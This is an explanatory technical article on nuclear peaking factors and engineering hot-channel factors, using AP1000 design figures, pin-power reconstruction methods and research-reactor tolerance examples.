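# Peaking factors and hot-channel factors in nuclear reactor design

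## Core power, coolant channels and the limits on fuel

A peaking factor is the ratio of the highest power in a reactor core to the core's average power. An engineering hot-channel factor is a further multiplier that accounts for differences between the core as built and its design, such as a fuel pellet that is slightly too dense or a coolant channel that is slightly too narrow. Designers need both because their computer models give reliable averages, but fuel fails at its hottest point. Two ratios recur throughout the subject, F_Q for the hottest point and F_ΔH for the hottest rod.

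### Pellets, rods, assemblies and channels

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, water flows up through the core, takes heat from the fuel and carries it to steam generators outside the core. This section uses the AP1000 as its example, a Westinghouse design whose core produces 3,400 megawatts of heat. Westinghouse described the reactor's thermal design in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, a licensing document for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

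The fuel is uranium dioxide, a ceramic, in cylindrical pellets less than half an inch tall. A 14-foot stack of pellets sits inside a sealed tube of zirconium alloy, the cladding, with a narrow helium-filled gap between them. Pellets and cladding together make a fuel rod 0.374 inches (9.5 millimetres) across. The cladding holds in the radioactive products of fission, and for design purposes "fuel damage" means a breach of the cladding.

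Fuel rods stand in square bundles called assemblies. According to the NRC training manual *Reactor Core and Vessel Design*, each AP1000 assembly has 17 × 17 positions, of which 264 hold fuel rods and 25 hold hollow tubes, called thimbles, for control rods and instruments. The core has 157 assemblies, so it has 41,448 fuel rods.

A coolant channel is the vertical space between neighbouring rods. It has no walls, so water can cross from one channel to the next, and small vanes on the rods' support grids help it mix. Most channels have fuel on every side, but those beside a thimble are unheated on one side, and designers analyse them separately. At 2,250 pounds per square inch, about 150 times atmospheric pressure, the water stays liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. It enters the AP1000 core at 535°F (279°C) and moves at 15.8 feet per second, so it passes the whole length of the fuel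 in under a second and leaves on average 81°F hotter.

### Average linear heat rate

The working measure of fuel power is the linear heat rate, the heat produced per unit length of rod. Its average over the core is a matter of division, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Heat Generation* (1992), a handbook chapter for plant staff, shows: take the total thermal power and divide it by the total length of fuel rod. For the AP1000 one correction comes first. Only 97.4 percent of the heat arises in the fuel itself, since some radiation escapes the rods and deposits its energy in the water and the metal around them. That gives

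average linear heat rate = (3,400,000 kW × 0.974) ÷ (157 × 264 × 14 ft) = 3,311,600 kW ÷ 580,272 ft ≈ 5.71 kW/ft.

The divisor is the total rod length, about 110 miles. Westinghouse lists 5.707 kW/ft in one comparison table of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* and 5.72 kW/ft in its thermal design. The difference comes from densification, a slight shrinkage of the pellets under irradiation, which shortens the stack and concentrates the same power in less length. The figure in general use is 5.72 kW/ft (18.8 kW/m).

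Heat flux is the rate at which heat crosses each unit area of cladding surface. Dividing the linear power of 5.72 kW/ft by the rod's circumference gives about 199,300 Btu per hour per square foot, the average heat flux in Westinghouse's table. For rods of nominal dimensions, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, so engineers can easily convert between them.

### The path of the heat

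Heat flows from the centre of a pellet to the water because the centre is hotter, and each layer on the way needs its own temperature difference to push the heat through. The temperature at the centre is therefore a sum:

T(centre) = T(water) + ΔT(water film) + ΔT(deposits) + ΔT(cladding) + ΔT(gap) + ΔT(pellet)

The first term depends on height because the water warms as it rises. The film is a thin layer of slow-moving water on the rod's surface. Where small bubbles form on that surface, they stir the film enough to keep the cladding within a few degrees of the water temperature. Corrosion products can build up on the cladding and insulate it. The gap is a considerable barrier to heat in new fuel, but the U.S. Department of Energy explains that the pellets swell and water pressure makes the cladding creep inward until they touch, after which the temperature difference across the gap falls.

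By far the largest term is usually the pellet's own, since uranium dioxide conducts heat badly. Westinghouse calculates it from the relation

∫ K(T) dT = f q′ ÷ 4π,

where K is the conductivity of the fuel, the integral runs from the temperature of the pellet's surface to that of its centre, q′ is the linear heat rate at that height, and f is a correction for the way power varies across the pellet. The pellet's diameter does not appear. A thick pellet and a thin one with the same linear heat rate have the same rise from surface to centre, which is a good reason for measuring fuel power by length.

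Over most of the temperature range, conductivity also falls as the fuel heats up, so the temperature rise from the pellet's surface to its centre grows faster than the power. With Westinghouse's formula for K, f set to one and a pellet surface at 750°F, a rate of 5.72 kW/ft puts the centre at roughly 1,440°F. Doubling the rate with the surface still at 750°F puts the centre at about 2,370°F, which makes the rise nearly 2.4 times as large. In a real rod, the surface would also get hotter.

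### Three ways for fuel to fail

Melting is the simplest limit. Fresh uranium dioxide melts at 5,080°F (2,804°C). Molten fuel changes shape and may attack the cladding, so the design has to keep the centre of every pellet solid in normal operation and in faults of moderate frequency, which are those expected to occur during a plant's life.

The second failure begins with a change in how the coolant boils. In nucleate boiling, bubbles form on the cladding and break away, carrying off heat very efficiently. If the heat flux goes too high, the bubbles crowd together and a film of vapour separates the cladding from the water. This is departure from nucleate boiling, or DNB. Because vapour conducts heat poorly, the cladding temperature jumps. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), written for boiling water reactors but describing the same physics, places the onset of DNB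 at the point where a slight rise in heat flux requires a very large rise in the temperature difference between cladding and coolant.

Designers measure the distance to this point with the departure from nucleate boiling ratio:

DNBR = heat flux predicted to cause DNB ÷ actual heat flux, both at the same place.

A higher ratio is better, and at 1.0 boiling is predicted to break down. The numerator comes from a correlation, a formula fitted to tests on bundles of heated rods, rather than from theory. It depends on the local pressure and flow, the fraction of steam in the water and the grid spacing. The correlation holds only within the ranges tested. WRB-2M, Westinghouse's main correlation for the AP1000, covers 1,495 to 2,425 pounds per square inch. At lower pressures, analysts switch to an older formula with a stricter limit.

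The third limit concerns a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the pellets still hold stored heat, and the fission products in them release more as they decay. With little water to carry this heat away, the cladding gets hotter. Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam, which weakens it and releases still more heat. The NRC training manual lists 2,200°F (1,204°C) as the limit for calculated cladding temperature.

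### Failure point, limit and nominal value

Each kind of fuel failure involves at least three distinct values: the point at which the fuel fails, the limit designers set short of that point, and the nominal value, which applies when every dimension, flow and temperature in the plant is as specified. Margin is the distance from a value to its limit.

To prevent melting, Westinghouse set a limit of 4,700°F on the calculated temperature at the centre of the fuel. This is 380°F below the melting point of fresh fuel, a margin that covers uncertainties in the calculation. The melting point falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per tonne of uranium, reaching about 4,730°F at 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne, a normal ceiling for a fuel rod. The smaller margin is partly offset because old fuel has less fissile material left and tends to run at lower power. For fuel used beyond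 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne, Westinghouse restricts the peak linear heat rate instead of relying on the fixed temperature limit.

The 4,700°F limit corresponds to 22.5 kW/ft. The core average is 5.72 kW/ft, and Westinghouse calculates that the local rate reaches at most 22.45 kW/ft during overpower faults and operator errors. By that calculation, the worst transient almost reaches the limit, so nearly all of the margin against melting lies between the limit and the failure point.

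The limits for DNB are set in more steps and are numerically above the failure point. The correlation does not fit its test data perfectly, so some rods would already have reached DNB at a predicted ratio of 1.0. Allowing for that scatter raises the acceptable minimum to 1.14. Uncertainty about plant conditions, fabrication and the computer codes raises it again, to between 1.21 and 1.25 depending on the type of channel and the event. Westinghouse claims that these limits give at least a 95 percent probability, with 95 percent confidence, that DNB does not occur on the most exposed rods. The safety analyses use a still higher limit to leave margin for effects such as rod bowing. At nominal full power the lowest DNBR is 2.80 in an ordinary channel and 2.74 beside a thimble.

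In normal operation, the outer surface of the cladding is close to the temperature of the water, roughly 1,500°F below the 2,200°F limit. No one designs the core around that limit, which is relevant only once the water is gone.

### Why total power says so little

These limits apply locally, not to the core as a whole. If one foot of one rod went from 5.72 to 22.5 kW/ft, the fuel there would reach its temperature limit. The core's total power would rise by only 17 kW out of 3,400,000 kW, about five parts in a million, which is too small a change for any measurement of total power to detect.

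Total power determines the average state of the water. Dividing the AP1000's heat output by the 107 million pounds of water that effectively cool the fuel each hour gives an average enthalpy rise (gain in heat content) of about 109 Btu per pound. Some channels are well above this average and others well below it, because the fission rate depends on the number of neutrons, which varies across the core. Neutrons tend to be most numerous near the middle, although control rods and the surrounding reflector flatten the distribution.

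The three failures also depend on different local quantities. Melting depends on the linear heat rate at one height in one rod. Cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident depends largely on the same rate, which determines how much heat the pellets there have stored and how much their fission products release as they decay. DNB depends on the local heat flux and on the heat the water has already absorbed lower in the channel. The lowest DNBR therefore usually lies downstream of the point with the highest heat flux, as Westinghouse notes in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, so a designer has to track the worst point and the worst channel separately.

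### What a core model can resolve

Core simulators, the programs that predict how power is distributed, have generally divided the core into blocks and solved for the average neutron population in each. A typical block is a quarter of an assembly in cross-section and several inches tall. This method does not find the worst point directly, because that would require calculating the power of every pellet.

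The *Catawba Nuclear Station UFSAR* (2019) is the safety analysis report of an American plant that also uses 17 × 17 assemblies. Each assembly is 8.4 inches wide, with rods half an inch apart from centre to centre. A six-inch-tall section of one quarter of an assembly contains 66 lengths of rod, or 33 feet of fuel and about a thousand pellets. The simulator first calculates a single number for the whole section.

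Resolution is the smallest region or difference that a model's variables, or an instrument, can tell apart. Sub-resolution error is the difference between the model's value for a region and the worst value somewhere inside that region. For a block B and linear heat rate q′,

sub-resolution error = (highest q′ anywhere in B) − (the model's value for B).

In a hypothetical example, a simulator gives 8.0 kW/ft for a block in which one pellet runs at 9.5 kW/ft. The error is 1.5 kW/ft, even if 8.0 is exactly the block's average. Such errors do not cancel across many blocks, because a block's maximum cannot be lower than its average. The same is true of any model whose variables are averages, including a world model, which predicts what would happen in the world as a result of an AI system's outputs.

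A finer calculation reduces the error but takes more computing, so designers use it selectively. Westinghouse's program for the flow of water through the core, VIPRE-01, represents the hot channels and their neighbours in detail and the rest of the core on a coarse mesh. This is reasonable if the analyst already knows where the hot channels are, which depends on the power distribution supplied by the simulator, and if the distant parts of the core hardly affect them. A study with an equivalent earlier program supports the second condition. It found that, for a given power in the hottest rod, the lowest DNBR was relatively insensitive to the distribution of power across the rest of the core. Simulators can also reconstruct the power of individual rods inside a block by combining the block solution with a separate detailed calculation of the assembly. Even then, the calculation uses nominal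 rods, identical wherever the drawings are identical, and does not resolve the small differences between pellets that manufacturing tolerances allow.

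## Nuclear peaking factors

Designers compare a calculated power distribution with the limits on fuel through two ratios. The heat flux hot-channel factor, F_Q, concerns one spot on one rod:

F_Q = highest linear heat rate anywhere in the core ÷ average linear heat rate.

The enthalpy-rise hot-channel factor, F_ΔH, concerns a rod over its full length:

F_ΔH = highest power of any single rod ÷ average power of a rod.

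The second name refers to the enthalpy that water gains as it flows up a channel. For a given flow, this gain is proportional to the total heat from the surrounding rods, regardless of where along their length they release it.

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* includes allowances for calculation error and manufacturing tolerances in F_Q. The nuclear peaking factor is F_Q without these allowances, the ratio for fuel built exactly as designed. F_ΔH is already a nuclear factor, and Westinghouse accounts for the tolerances separately when it calculates the DNBR. The design values for the AP1000's first core are 2.60 for F_Q and 1.65 for F_ΔH.

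### Why a core needs both limits

The limit on F_Q comes largely from the loss-of-coolant accident. The reference page *Heat Flux Hot Channel Factor* explains that capping the linear heat rate keeps the cladding below its temperature limit during such an accident. The cap cannot prevent DNB by itself, because a rod with a flat axial power shape could run at the F_Q limit along its whole length, heating the water beside it at the maximum rate all the way up. Near the top, the water would be so hot that a much lower heat flux would cause DNB, but the actual heat flux would still be at the limit.

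Three hypothetical rods, each the hottest in its core, show that meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. F_Q here is the product of the two preceding columns, increased by 8 percent for the allowances.

| Axial shape | Rod power ÷ average rod power (F_ΔH) | Peak ÷ mean along the rod | F_Q | Against limits of 2.60 and 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.59 | Meets F_Q, exceeds F_ΔH |
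| Sharply peaked | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.92 | Exceeds F_Q, meets F_ΔH |
| Moderate | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.42 | Meets both |

The flat rod produces 45 percent more heat than the F_ΔH limit allows. The AP1000's average enthalpy rise is 109 Btu per pound. Assuming average flow and no mixing with other channels, coolant in a channel surrounded by rods at the limit would gain about 180 Btu per pound, and coolant in a channel surrounded by copies of the flat rod would gain about 262.

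Mixing with cooler water from neighbouring channels helps the hot channel in a real core, so the DNBR calculation needs an assumption about the power of neighbouring rods. Westinghouse artificially raises the hottest rod to the full peaking factor of 1.65 and gives the rest of its assembly a nearly uniform power. This assumption is pessimistic because it leaves no much cooler water nearby to mix with the water in the hot channel.

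### The four terms of F_Q

Westinghouse writes F_Q as a product:

F_Q = F_XY × F_Z × F_U × F_Q^E

- F_XY is the horizontal peak. It is the highest power density in the horizontal plane that contains the hot spot, divided by the average in that plane.
- F_Z is the vertical term, the power per unit height in that plane divided by the average over the height of the core.
- F_U is 1.05 and allows for error in the calculated power distribution. Its support comes from comparisons with measurements in operating reactors.
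- F_Q^E is the engineering factor, 1.03, which covers manufacturing variations in such things as enrichment and pellet density.

The average power of the plane appears in the denominator of F_XY and the numerator of F_Z, so it cancels when the two are multiplied, leaving the peak local power divided by the core average. Splitting this ratio into two factors is useful because the horizontal pattern and the vertical profile have different causes, and Westinghouse still uses a one-dimensional program for some calculations of the vertical profile.

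F_XY measures the horizontal power peak in a single plane, whereas F_ΔH is based on each rod's power summed over all planes. The two are equal only if the horizontal power pattern is the same at every height. A control rod inserted halfway, for example, makes the pattern in the upper half of the core different from that in the lower half. The design limit applies only to the product of the horizontal and vertical peaking factors, so a core may have a sharper horizontal peak if its vertical profile is flatter.

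### How much of the 2.60 is allowance

Dividing 2.60 by 1.05 and by 1.03 gives 2.40, which is the part that comes out of the core calculation. Starting from the average linear heat rate of 5.72 kW/ft, the peak builds up as follows:

| Step | Multiplier | Linear heat rate (kW/ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Core average | – | 5.72 |
| Computed peak, F_XY × F_Z | 2.40 | 13.75 |
| Calculation error, F_U | 1.05 | 14.44 |
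| Manufacturing tolerances, F_Q^E | 1.03 | 14.87 |
| Reactor at 101 percent power | 1.01 | 15.02 |

The last step allows for a 1 percent error in measuring total power. Westinghouse includes this allowance in the 15.0 kW/ft it quotes as the peak for normal operation, although it is not part of F_Q.

About seven-eighths of the rise from 5.72 to 14.87 kW/ft therefore comes from peaking that the model predicts. The two allowances add only 8 percent to the computed peak, so treating 2.60 as a safety factor against the model's errors would be a serious mistake. If the core were in its worst permitted state and the true peak exceeded the calculated one by more than 8 percent, F_Q would exceed 2.60.

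Westinghouse also gives a factor of 1.056 for rod bow, a bending of the rods that changes the water gaps between them. Multiplying by this as well would bring the allowance to 14 percent. However, Westinghouse combines independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 8.1 percent for 5, 3 and 5.6 percent. Multiplying the 5 and 3 percent factors alone, without rod bow, also gives about 8 percent.

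A core in steady operation usually has more margin than a peaking factor of 2.40 implies. With no control rods inserted, the AP1000's F_ΔH is about 1.40 early in its first cycle, and Westinghouse lists vertical peaking factors of 1.34 and 1.27 for an older, shorter core. Multiplying these gives a rough nuclear peak of 1.8 or 1.9. The difference between this and 2.40 allows for unfavourable power shapes, so a core that has moved into one of those shapes no longer has the extra margin.

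### What shapes the peak

Power peaking depends first on the loading pattern, the arrangement of fuel in the core. In the AP1000's first core, assemblies with 2.35 and 3.40 percent uranium-235 form a checkerboard in the middle. Assemblies with 4.45 percent are placed around the edge, where neutrons leak out and power would otherwise be very low. Some rods also contain or carry boron, a neutron absorber that burns away over the cycle. Near the start of the cycle, the calculated assembly power still ranges from 1.29 times the average at the centre to 0.44 times at the edge.

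Burnup, the energy a given mass of fuel has already produced, then flattens the power distribution. Assemblies with high power use up their uranium-235 faster, so their share of the power falls. By the end of the cycle, the central assembly's relative power has fallen from 1.29 to 0.98, and the hottest assembly's is 1.14. F_ΔH falls from 1.40 to 1.32.

Inserting control rods raises peaking factors. A rod absorbs neutrons nearby, so other parts of the core must produce more power to keep the total the same. When two banks of weakly absorbing "gray" rods are inserted near the start of the cycle, the relative power of one assembly drops from 1.26 to 0.97 while that of another rises from 1.26 to 1.32, and F_ΔH rises from 1.40 to 1.48. The highest typical F_ΔH, 1.60, is close to the limit of 1.65. It occurs with the bank that operators use to adjust the power balance between the top and bottom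 of the core.

Xenon-135 is harder to follow because its effect depends on the core's recent history. It absorbs neutrons strongly and forms mostly from the fission product iodine-135, which decays over several hours. If power shifts towards the bottom of the core, the extra neutrons destroy xenon there and power rises further. Hours later, the additional iodine has decayed into new xenon, which shifts power back towards the top. Total power can stay constant during this oscillation.

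Westinghouse cites two tests in a 12-foot core in which operators briefly moved a control bank and then monitored the vertical power balance. Early in the cycle, the power oscillated with a period of 32.4 hours and the oscillation died away. Around mid-cycle, the period was 27.2 hours and the oscillation died away about a third as fast. At higher burnup, the natural damping disappeared almost entirely. The AP1000 core is two feet taller and slightly less stable, so it relies on its control rods to suppress vertical oscillations. Xenon barely affects the horizontal power distribution, and F_ΔH is 1.406 without it and 1.403 with it.

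### The bounding envelope

Westinghouse examines several thousand cases to find the worst F_Q, because rods, xenon and burnup combine in too many ways for a single calculation to cover. Its analysts vary the power level, the rod positions and the point in the fuel cycle, and use a xenon model to generate a wide range of distributions that the core could reach. For each case they calculate the power at every height, then multiply it by the factors of 1.05 and 1.03. They plot the resulting peaks against height and draw a line above them all, called the bounding envelope. For the AP1000, this envelope corresponds to 15.0 kW/ft at every elevation. The analysts also check each shape against the limits for a loss-of-coolant accident.

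Several thousand cases only sample a continuous range, so a worse shape could in principle lie between two of them. The argument that this is unlikely is that power varies smoothly with height and the nuclear design determines which vertical shapes are possible. Westinghouse can therefore express the boundaries in quantities that operators can observe, mainly the power level, the rod positions and the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core.

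The envelope is valid only if all the rods in a bank move together to within a specified number of steps, the banks move in their planned sequence and stay within their insertion limits, and operators control the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core. In the AP1000, an online system normally tracks the power distribution through detectors inside the core and compares it directly with the limits. The precalculated envelope is a fallback when that system is out of service.

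Equipment faults and operator errors can break those rules, so Westinghouse analyses them separately, including uncontrolled withdrawal of control rods, rods in the wrong position, and an operator's failure to correct a bad power distribution. Westinghouse assumes that the reactor shuts down at or below 118 percent power. The highest local rate in such events is 22.45 kW/ft, which is at least 3.3 times the average, even when that average is taken at 118 percent power. The 2.60 bound applies only to normal operation, and the protection system has to cover these faults and errors.

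### Recovering the power of individual rods

All of these calculations require the power of individual fuel rods, also called pins. Designers calculate it from the simulator's block solution by pin-power reconstruction. *Specifications and User Guide for NAP* (Chambon, 2014) describes one program that does this. In outline, the method has five steps.

1. Calculate one assembly in full detail. A transport calculation follows neutrons by position, direction and energy through the pellets, cladding and water. It usually treats the assembly as if identical copies surrounded it on all sides. Westinghouse's program for this step, PHOENIX-P, divides neutron energies into 42 or 70 groups.
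2. Replace each block with a uniform material, a step called homogenisation. A cross-section measures how likely a material is to react with a neutron, and the block's cross-section is an average weighted by neutron flux (the local intensity of neutrons): Σ_block = sum of (Σ × φ × V) ÷ sum of (φ × V), where Σ, φ and V are the cross-section, flux and volume of each small region. A further correction, which the program finds by repeated trial, makes the coarse calculation reproduce the reaction rates of the detailed one.
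3. Solve the whole core with these uniform blocks, using diffusion theory. This is a simpler description in which neutrons flow from regions of high flux to regions of low flux, much as heat flows through a solid.
4. Interpolate the smooth flux from the core solution to the position of each rod.
5. Multiply that flux by a shape factor for the rod, taken from the assembly calculation, and by the rod's own cross-section and volume.

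The last step gives

fission rate in a rod = Σ_rod × φ_core at the rod × shape factor × V_rod,

and the rod's power is proportional to this rate. The core solution supplies the broad slope of the flux across the assembly, and the shape factor supplies what Chambon calls the ripple on top of it.

Westinghouse's results for one assembly near the centre of the AP1000 show the two parts. Early in the cycle, the assembly runs at 1.285 times the average power. Its hottest rods are at 1.396, nearly 9 percent higher. They stand beside the thimble in the middle, where the extra water slows neutrons and raises the fission rate. The rods at two opposite corners are at 1.136 and 1.124, a slope of only about 1 percent, so almost all the variation in this assembly is ripple. By the end of the cycle, the hottest rods are only 5 percent above the assembly's average.

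The correction can be much larger elsewhere. At the end of the cycle, no assembly exceeds 1.143 times the average, but the hottest rod in the core is at 1.324 times the average, so it must be at least 16 percent above the average of its own assembly. The 8 percent of allowances in F_Q could not cover that difference, so a designer who used only assembly averages would need a much larger factor.

### Where reconstruction goes wrong

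According to Aalto University's *Lecture 8* (2019), homogenisation condenses the physics into a handful of constants and entirely loses the spatial distribution of the reaction rates. Reconstruction takes this distribution from the assembly calculation rather than the core solution, so it is accurate to the extent that the assembly in the core resembles the one in that calculation.

The weak point here is the assumption that an assembly's neighbours are identical to it. A fresh assembly beside a depleted one, or beside one with a control rod in it, receives neutrons with a different mix of energies than it would from copies of itself. Lippens, in a master's thesis that applied homogenisation to single rod cells instead of whole assemblies, reports accurate reaction rates when a cell's neighbours are of the same type. With strongly differing neighbours, the errors reach 15 percent. These are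 errors in the cross-sections, not in rod power, and Lippens reduced them considerably by correcting the cross-sections for the actual mix of energies. Designers have long known of the problem. When Rempe, Smith and Henry added reconstruction to a widely used core simulator, in *SIMULATE-3 Pin Power Reconstruction* (1989), they kept the shape factors from single assemblies but included a detailed treatment of how neighbours alter each other's neutron energies.

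Errors in the core solution also carry over to the results for the fuel rods, because step 5 multiplies by the core flux. Diffusion theory is least reliable where flux changes abruptly. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (2025) notes that the diffusion equation with homogenised materials is not valid near localised neutron absorbers. Control rods are such absorbers and are also among the main causes of high peaks.

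A third difficulty is that the calculated flux can jump at the boundary between two assemblies, where the real flux is continuous. This can happen with the simplest way of scaling the block solutions, which preserves each assembly's average flux. Chambon describes alternative scalings that remove or reduce the jump by matching the flux in the narrow water gap between assemblies. However, the original method guarantees continuity only for the detailed assembly flux, not for the flux in the core solution.

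### A fast reactor modelled in two dimensions

Reconstruction relies on an existing detailed calculation. *Reactor Hot Spot Analysis* (Vilim, 1985) deals with a design for which part of that detail was missing. The reactor was a small liquid-metal fast reactor, which uses fast neutrons and a metal coolant instead of water. It had 19 assemblies, a thermal power of 39 megawatts and no control rods. Six hinged reflectors around the core controlled the reactor by opening to let neutrons escape and closing to send them back.

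The physics model covered only radius and height, and it replaced the six reflectors with a continuous ring whose density represented how far they had closed. In the real core, power near the edge would vary around the circumference, depending on whether a reflector or an opening was nearby. The model averaged out this variation, so it did not show the local peaks. A shape factor restored the power variation inside an assembly, but none was applied to these peaks near the edge.

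Vilim assigned the missing dimension an error of 1 percent, which he called "somewhat arbitrary", and gave a physical argument for keeping it small. At the start of the fuel's life the reflectors are open, but the hottest channel is in the central assembly, where direction makes little difference. By the end the hottest channel has moved to the edge, but the reflectors have closed into a complete ring and the variation has gone. The argument is good for the start and end of the cycle but weaker for the time between, when the hottest channel is moving outwards and the reflectors are still partly open. Vilim gave no separate calculation for that period.

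Vilim estimated the other parts of the error in a similar way. Raising the density of the ring from 60 to 70 percent changed power at the core's mid-height by about 6 percent, so he assumed a density error of 5 percent and allowed 3 percent for its effect on power. He added 1 percent for using diffusion theory at the edge of the core and 1 percent for interpolating from the coarse grid to individual rods. The total, 6 percent, is slightly more than the AP1000's 5 percent for calculation error, but much less evidence supports it. Vilim regarded it as provisional until someone ran a detailed simulation or an experiment.

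## Engineering hot-channel factors

Nuclear peaking factors are calculated for fuel that matches its drawings exactly. Engineering hot-channel factors account for departures from those drawings and for errors in the formulas used to predict cooling.

*Engineering Hot Channel Factors for Nuclear Reactor Design* (LeTourneau and Grimble, 1956) is an early account of the method. LeTourneau and Grimble estimated how each small deviation in fuel dimensions from manufacturing tolerances, and each departure from ideal coolant flow, affected the channel's enthalpy rise, the temperature difference across the water film and the maximum heat flux. Their examples used flat parallel fuel plates with rectangular channels between them. A fuel plate is a thin layer of uranium-bearing material, the "meat", between two sheets of cladding. Some research reactors still use such plates, and the arithmetic is easier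 to follow for plates than for rod bundles.

### From a tolerance to a multiplier

Each cause has its own subfactor. Vilim defines it by starting from the sum of temperature differences between the coolant inlet and the point of interest. The analyst changes one input, such as the width of a channel, leaves the others at their nominal values and recalculates one term of the sum:

subfactor = F(X₁, …, Xⱼ + Δxⱼ, …, Xₙ) ÷ F(X₁, …, Xⱼ, …, Xₙ).

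F is the term, the X's are the nominal inputs and Δxⱼ is the error in the jth input. For a random variation, Vilim sets Δxⱼ to one standard deviation. For a bias, an error with the same sign everywhere, he uses the bias itself. Other designers use the largest deviation the specification allows or the largest measured.

Fuel loading is the simplest case. Woodruff (1997), in *Evaluation and Selection of Hot Channel (Peaking) Factors for Research Reactor Applications*, used a University of Michigan specification of 9.28 ± 0.18 grams of uranium-235 per plate. A plate at the upper limit has 1.9 percent more uranium-235 than nominal and produces about that much more heat, so the subfactor is 1.02.

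The drawings let the plate thickness vary by 0.002 inches, about 3 percent of a 0.060-inch plate, but they do not specify whether the extra material is fuel meat or cladding. Woodruff pessimistically assumed that it is all meat. Because the meat is only 0.030 inches thick, the extra 0.002 inches would then increase the heat flux by 7 percent.

### Heat flux, coolant and surface

Woodruff groups the subfactors into three engineering factors, one for each quantity that a deviation can change:

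- heat flux in the hot channel = Fq × nominal heat flux
- coolant temperature rise = Fb × Q ÷ (c × m)
- temperature difference between surface and coolant = Fh × heat flux ÷ h

Q is the rate at which the coolant takes up heat, c is its specific heat and m is its mass flow rate. The heat transfer coefficient, h, is the heat flux per degree of temperature difference between the surface and the coolant. Fq corresponds to F_Q^E in the AP1000, the factor of 1.03, and not to the F_Q of the previous section, which includes the nuclear peak.

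The heat flux in the third line already includes Fq, so the temperature of the cladding surface in the hot channel is

T(surface) = T(inlet) + Fb × ΔT(coolant) + Fq × Fh × ΔT(film),

where the two differences have their nominal values.

A single factor on heat flux would misrepresent many of these effects. A narrow channel carries less water, so the water gets hotter, but the heat flux from the plates stays the same. A small patch of extra uranium raises the heat flux at one spot but adds very little to the total heat in the channel. Woodruff's example is a small reactor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with an assumed power of 200 kW. Applying Fh alone raised the peak cladding temperature by 13.1°C and left the coolant temperature unchanged. Applying Fb alone raised the coolant's outlet temperature by 2.6°C and the peak cladding temperature by 3.3°C.

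The same defect can raise one temperature and lower another, so a single factor for both would adjust one of them in the wrong direction. If a fuel pellet sits off-centre in its cladding, the gap narrows on one side and more heat flows out there. Vilim notes that this makes the cladding hotter at that point but lowers the temperature at the centre of the fuel. He therefore applied a subfactor of 1.14 to the film and cladding when calculating the cladding temperature, with a further allowance for random variation, and a subfactor of 1.0 when calculating the fuel temperature.

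The effect of a subfactor also depends on the size of the term it multiplies. At the cladding hot spot in Vilim's small fast reactor, the nominal coolant temperature rise is 309°F, while the temperature difference across the liquid-metal film is 7°F. A film subfactor of 1.8 therefore adds less than 6°F on its own, while a coolant subfactor of 1.14 adds 43°F.

### A channel that is too narrow

The effect of a narrow channel takes more work, because narrowing changes both the amount of water and its speed. Woodruff's derivation compares a hot channel with a nominal one. Pumped water enters both from the same space and leaves into the same space, so the pressure drop along them is equal:

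Δp = f × (L ÷ D) × ρv² ÷ 2.

Here f is the friction factor, L the length of the channel, D its hydraulic diameter, ρ the density of the water and v its speed. For a wide, flat channel, D is about twice the thickness t. In turbulent flow, f is proportional to (vD)^(−α), where the exponent α is usually between 0.2 and 0.25. Substituting this into the equation makes the pressure drop proportional to v^(2−α) ÷ D^(1+α). Since the pressure drop is the same in both channels,

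v(hot) ÷ v(nominal) = [t(hot) ÷ t(nominal)]^((1+α)/(2−α)).

With α = 0.2 the exponent is 2/3. In a channel 10 percent too narrow, the water therefore moves 6.8 percent more slowly.

The coolant temperature rise is inversely proportional to the flow area multiplied by the speed, and the area is proportional to t. The subfactor for coolant temperature is therefore

f_b = [t(nominal) ÷ t(hot)]^(3/(2−α)) = (1 ÷ 0.9)^(5/3) ≈ 1.19.

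The channel carries 16 percent less water, which warms by 19 percent more.

For the surface, Woodruff uses the usual correlation for turbulent flow, in which h is proportional to (vD)^0.8 ÷ D. This gives

f_h = [t(nominal) ÷ t(hot)]^((0.4+α)/(2−α)) = (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.04.

The surface subfactor is much smaller because two effects partly cancel. Slower water reduces h by about 5.5 percent, but the narrower gap directly raises h by about 2 percent. The choice of α makes little difference, since α = 0.25 gives subfactors of 1.20 and 1.04.

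The derivation assumes that a pump drives the flow, that the flow is turbulent, and that the water's density, viscosity and specific heat are constant. These assumptions fail in natural convection, where water rises through the core because heating makes it less dense, so the flow in each channel depends on the heat it receives. The Worcester reactor, rated at 10 kW, is cooled this way, so Woodruff calculated its subfactors with a natural-convection program instead. For the same 10 percent narrowing, he obtained 1.16 for the coolant and 1.14 for the surface. The turbulent formula would have slightly overestimated the coolant subfactor and greatly underestimated the surface subfactor.

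The 10 percent figure was an assumption. The drawings allow the channel to be only about 6 percent too narrow, although that tolerance excludes bowing of the plates.

### Measured plates in the APPR-1

The APPR-1 was a small US Army power reactor with plate fuel. After Oak Ridge National Laboratory had manufactured fuel elements for it, Brondel recalculated the hot-channel factors from the largest deviations observed in the finished elements (*APPR-1 Hot Channel Factors*, 1957).

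Brondel gave each cause two subfactors. Like Fb, the average subfactor concerns the coolant temperature rise, and it can apply along the whole channel. The local subfactor concerns the temperature difference across the film, so it combines what Woodruff separates into Fq and Fh. It can apply at only a few points.

| Cause | Deviation used | Average subfactor | Local subfactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate spacing, nominally 0.133 in | 0.003 in too narrow on average, 0.007 in too wide locally | 1.023 | 1.056 |
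| Uranium content | 0.5% high on average, 1.0% locally | 1.005 | 1.010 |
| Meat thickness, nominally 0.020 in | 0.0008 in thick on average, 0.0013 in locally | 1.040 | 1.065 |
| Cladding thickness, nominally 0.005 in | 0.0002 in thin on average, 0.0004 in locally | 1.003 | 1.005 |
| Flow through the inlet orifice | 4% low | 1.042 | 1.033 |
| Higher neutron flux at the plate's edge | 25% high locally | 1.00 | 1.25 |
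| Product | | 1.117 | 1.474 |

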